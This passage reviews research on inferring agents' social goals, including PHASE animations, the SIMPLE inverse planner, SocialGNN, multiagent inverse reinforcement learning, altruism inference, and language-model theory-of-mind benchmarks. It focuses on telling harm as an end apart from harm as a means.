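For *PHASE*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) made 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Two agents move around a walled area with four landmarks and can grab and carry up to two objects found there. The agents obey simulated physics, differ in strength and see only what is in front of them. In one scene, a weak agent struggles with an object until the other comes to help. In another, the second agent takes the object away.

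An agent has either one of 14 physical goals, such as carrying an object to a landmark, or a social goal, which is to help or to hinder. Its reward is

R_A = (1 − |α|) × r(A's own goal) + α × r(B's goal) − c_A

where α is 1 for a helper, −1 for a hinderer and 0 for an agent with a physical goal. When α is −1, the first term disappears, so a hinderer wants nothing but B's failure. In this world, hindering is always harm as an end. No agent hinders B for the sake of a later gain, and none wants a landmark for itself while also wishing B ill.

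Netanyahu and colleagues also built an inverse planner, SIMPLE. It starts with guesses about the agents' goals, strengths and social weights, based on visible cues such as which landmark an agent ends up near. It then simulates how such agents would have moved and compares the simulated paths with the real ones. It picks a stretch of the video, usually one where the two differ a lot, and makes a new guess from that stretch. It tends to keep the new guess if the paths then match better. The researchers ran 15 sets of guesses through six rounds of this process.

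The table shows how often people, SIMPLE and two neural networks gave the right answer for the 100 test videos.

| | Agent's goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 99% |
| SIMPLE | 87% | 88% |
| Network that tracks each agent, then the pair | 40.5% | 77% |
| Network designed for group activities | 48.5% | 61% |

SIMPLE had a large advantage over the networks because it runs its simulations with the same planner and physics engine that produced the videos, while the networks had to learn from 320 examples. It would not have the same advantage with real people, because nobody has the planner that produces their behaviour.

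One of the networks came much closer to SIMPLE on relationships than on goals. The relationship question is less detailed than the goal question and has only three answers: friendly, neutral and adversarial. "Adversarial" covers both an agent hindering another and two agents who want to carry the same object to different landmarks. A program can therefore get the relationship right without distinguishing an agent that aims to harm another from one that does harm as a side effect of pursuing its own goal.

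### A network that doesn't infer goals

In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) asked whether a program could judge these relationships without inferring goals. Their program, SocialGNN, turns each video frame into a graph. Every agent and object is a point with a position, velocity, angle and size, and a line joins any two that are touching. A neural network processes the graphs in order and labels the pair friendly, neutral or adversarial.

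Malik and Isik trained the model on human answers. They collected ratings of all 500 videos from 308 people, with at least ten per video. The table compares the most common answer for each video with the social goals in the simulation.

| Most common answer | Helping goal | No social goal | Hindering goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 114 | 80 | 4 |
| Neutral | 12 | 96 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 120 | 67 |

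In 120 of the 190 videos that people called adversarial, each agent was pursuing its own goal and neither had the goal of hindering the other. People weren't necessarily mistaken, because the full answer was "Adversarial/Competitive", which also fits rivals. But a program trained on these answers learns to put rivals and hinderers in the same class, so even a perfect score would not show that it could tell them apart.

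SocialGNN matched people's answers significantly more often than SIMPLE did on new videos of a familiar kind. SIMPLE did better on the 100 videos with new layouts and new kinds of interaction, though it needed thousands of times as much computing power. A similar network without the graph did worse than SocialGNN, even when Malik and Isik gave it information about which things were touching. SocialGNN also got worse when they removed the graph's links between agents and objects, so information about contact between the two agents was not enough for it to do as well.

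Visual cues did much better here than in the cue-based model of 2009. The comparison with SIMPLE is uneven, though, because SocialGNN was trained on people's answers to 300 similar videos and SIMPLE was never fitted to such answers. SocialGNN also doesn't infer what the agents want. Malik and Isik accept that understanding why two people are fighting requires a model of their minds. Distinguishing an end from a means is the same kind of question.

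People may well use both methods. Malik and Isik compared which videos people and programs treated as alike, and found that each program explained part of people's judgments that the other didn't. In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 25 people watching ten-second PHASE videos. They expected SocialGNN to match activity in a region that responds to the sight of people interacting, and SIMPLE to match activity in a region involved in reasoning about minds. Instead, in both regions, each program explained some activity that the other didn't. SocialGNN's match peaked in the early to middle part of the video, while SIMPLE's grew steadily. This would fit a quick visual impression followed by slower reasoning about goals, but the timing comes from an exploratory analysis and was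 clear in only one of the two regions.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with several agents

Standard IRL treats B as part of A's surroundings. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) developed a version of IRL for teams whose members don't know one another's goals and have to infer them as they work.

The method first estimates what each agent could have believed about its teammate. It starts with a short list of profiles, each a possible reward function, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action the teammate takes. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL to one agent at a time, alongside a simulated teammate that behaves as those beliefs predict.

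Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescue mission. A Medic and an Explorer search a grid for victims. Only the Medic can treat a victim, and both agents must be in the same place to evacuate one. The Medic can call for help, and the Explorer's reward includes a weight for coming when called. The researchers set the weights, recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, and checked whether the method could recover them from the recordings.

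| Assumed profiles of the teammate | Medic: evacuating (true weight 0.63) | Medic: waiting (0.03) | Explorer: coming when called (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, known for certain | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| True, opposite or no goals | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| No goals, task only or social only | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Opposite goals, known for certain | Did not settle | Did not settle | Did not settle |

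The Explorer's estimated weight for coming when called ranged from almost zero to more than twice its true value, depending on the profiles. Yet simulated Explorers with these three sets of weights matched the original's behaviour about as closely as a new run with the true weights did. Because of this identifiability problem, the method can predict the Explorer's behaviour quite well without establishing how helpful the Explorer is.

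When the teammate was assumed to have opposite goals, the method gave no answer. This is probably because evacuating a victim takes two agents, so if the Explorer avoids victims, no weights for the Medic can reproduce the recorded rescues. In a further test, the agents started out unsure of each other's goals and learned them during the mission. The recovered weights again reproduced their behaviour closely.

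This goes further in one respect than the 2009 inverse planner, in which A always knows what B wants. But it doesn't give the Explorer a second-order goal. The Explorer is rewarded for coming when called, which is like rewarding A for standing in whichever doorway B is heading for. An Explorer who noticed the Medic was in trouble but heard no call would have no such reason to go. The mission also contains no hindering, so it can't test any distinction between kinds of harm.

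Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, added the missing term. For two agents, their reward is

R_A = r_A + λ r_B

where r_A and r_B are what each agent wants for itself and λ is A's social weight. Unlike a hinderer in PHASE, this A can want food and also wish B ill.

They prove that watching a single group generally leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even if the observer knows every λ. But if the agents choose by softmax and the observer sees each of them in two groups that differ enough, their behaviour determines every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Changing A's companions works like changing his environment. Suppose C, who never leaves however hungry he gets, takes B's place in the field. If A only wanted the field to himself, he has no reason to shut C out, but if his λ is negative, he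 still does. If C wanted the same things as B and behaved just like him, the observer would learn nothing from the swap.

In simulations, estimates of λ were more accurate with data from several groups than from one. In randomly generated three-player games, the best version of the method had an error of 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same total amount of data from one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly spiteful chefs worked in pairs and could pass each other ingredients or block the cooking pot. The error was 0.008 with data on all three pairs and 0.076 with data on one pair.

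Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to control a new kitchen partner with any chosen λ, where a higher λ makes the partner kinder to the chef. When the rewards came from an earlier method applied to one pair, raising λ didn't help the chef and sometimes left him worse off. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the chef did better as λ rose, and almost exactly as well as he would have if the partner had known his true reward.

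Of these systems, this one comes closest to separating harm as an end from harm as a means. A negative λ represents a wish for the other's loss in itself, and r_A can account for anything A gains as a result. But the separation depends on λ being the same towards everyone. If A hates only B, he will leave the gate open for C, and the method will tend to infer that he had wanted the field. It also assumes that the agents know what the others want. Its prior is uniform over λ from −5 to 5, so the chance of ill will before any evidence is even, which is higher than the money games support.

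*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which is designed for recordings of animals, where the observer has no model of how the environment works. The researchers look for rewards that fit the behaviour and don't claim to find the only true ones. In one of their simulations, an adversary tries to keep another agent away from a landmark. When the agents could move in any direction, the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.72 for the agent trying to reach the landmark, but only 0.34 for the adversary.

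They also studied five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse led and the other followed, and the followers' inferred reward rose sharply when they were close to their partners. A follower may like company, or it may stay close because neither mouse gets anything until both arrive. The inferred reward could reflect either, so it is unclear even for this friendly behaviour whether closeness is an end or a means.

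### Language models

Most of these tests use simple shapes or grids, and *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of social reasoning, criticises PHASE for lacking human-like interactions. An earlier test, *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), is set in a simulated household. It has 900 multiple-choice questions about 225 interactions between two people, and a program must combine a video and a text to understand each interaction.

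In one test question, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica directs him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. The task is to decide whether, assuming Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, she is trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him or indifferent to his goals. The answer is that she is trying to hinder him. The assumption is necessary because she might have been trying to help if she was wrong about what the cabinet contained.

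People answered 94 per cent of the questions about social goals correctly. The best general-purpose model scored 46 per cent, and guessing would give 33 per cent. Shi and colleagues found that the models were particularly poor at identifying hindering, and often classified it as a failed attempt to help.

Their own system, LIMP, scored 68 per cent by using a language model for inverse planning. LIMP has the model estimate how likely Jessica's words and actions would be if she wanted to hinder Kevin and knew where the magazine was. It does the same for the other possible answers and applies Bayes' rule. GPT-4o, the model that supplied these probabilities, scored only 40 per cent when it answered the questions directly. Apparently it was better at judging how a hinderer would behave than at recognising one. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of the actions raised its score across all types of question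 only from 51 to 53 per cent, so misreading the video was not its main problem.

These scores are for models from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. The questions also have limits that apply to any model. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that MuMA-ToM covers only three social goals and two agents. Jessica may hinder Kevin because she enjoys his frustration or because she wants to read the magazine first, and "hinder" is the right answer in both cases. A pair of questions could distinguish these motives. In one, Jessica sends Kevin to the wrong cabinet and sits down with the magazine. In the other, she sends him to the wrong cabinet on her way out of the house and leaves the magazine where it is.

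Both PHASE and MuMA-ToM fix the possible social goals in advance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, tried to remove that limit. Their program asks a language model which mental states matter in a given story, such as a goal or a belief, and has it propose a few possible values for each. The language model also estimates the probabilities that inverse planning needs. The program then rates the resulting model by

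U = −H − α × (number of mental states)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain, and α here is the penalty for complexity. If U is too low, the program adds another mental state or takes earlier events into account. Zhang and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on several tests.

This lets the program consider a motive that no researcher listed, including harm as a means. But the program stops when it is confident, and it can be confident because a motive was left out. For example, after the gate has been shut five times to the disadvantage of whoever shut it, the first observer is almost certain that the harm is an end if his list of motives omits the field (H is about 0.01), but still unsure whether the harm is a means or an end if the list includes it (H is about 0.50). The incomplete list therefore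 gets the higher rating. The program also discards hypotheses that the language model considers unlikely, which saves computation but could remove a rare motive such as spite before there is enough evidence for it.

A language model's own situation can also affect what it infers. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit based on 160 negotiations between language models. Each negotiator had a private table showing how many points each of five issues was worth to it. Afterwards, a model read the transcripts and inferred which issue was worth most to one of the negotiators.

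The researchers gave this reader its own points table, and changed the table while keeping the transcript the same. When the reader's priorities matched the negotiator's, it named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6 per cent of the time. When the reader's priorities were the reverse of the negotiator's, the figure fell to 51.6 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent, so the reader did use the transcript, but it also seems to have relied on its own priorities where the evidence was incomplete. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 points. The reader was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

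In terms of Bayes' rule, the reader behaved as if its own payoffs were part of its prior about other people. Li and colleagues used only one model as the reader, and none of their questions concerned harm. If the same bias applies to harm, a model that benefits from an empty field would more readily conclude that A shut the gate to get an empty field.
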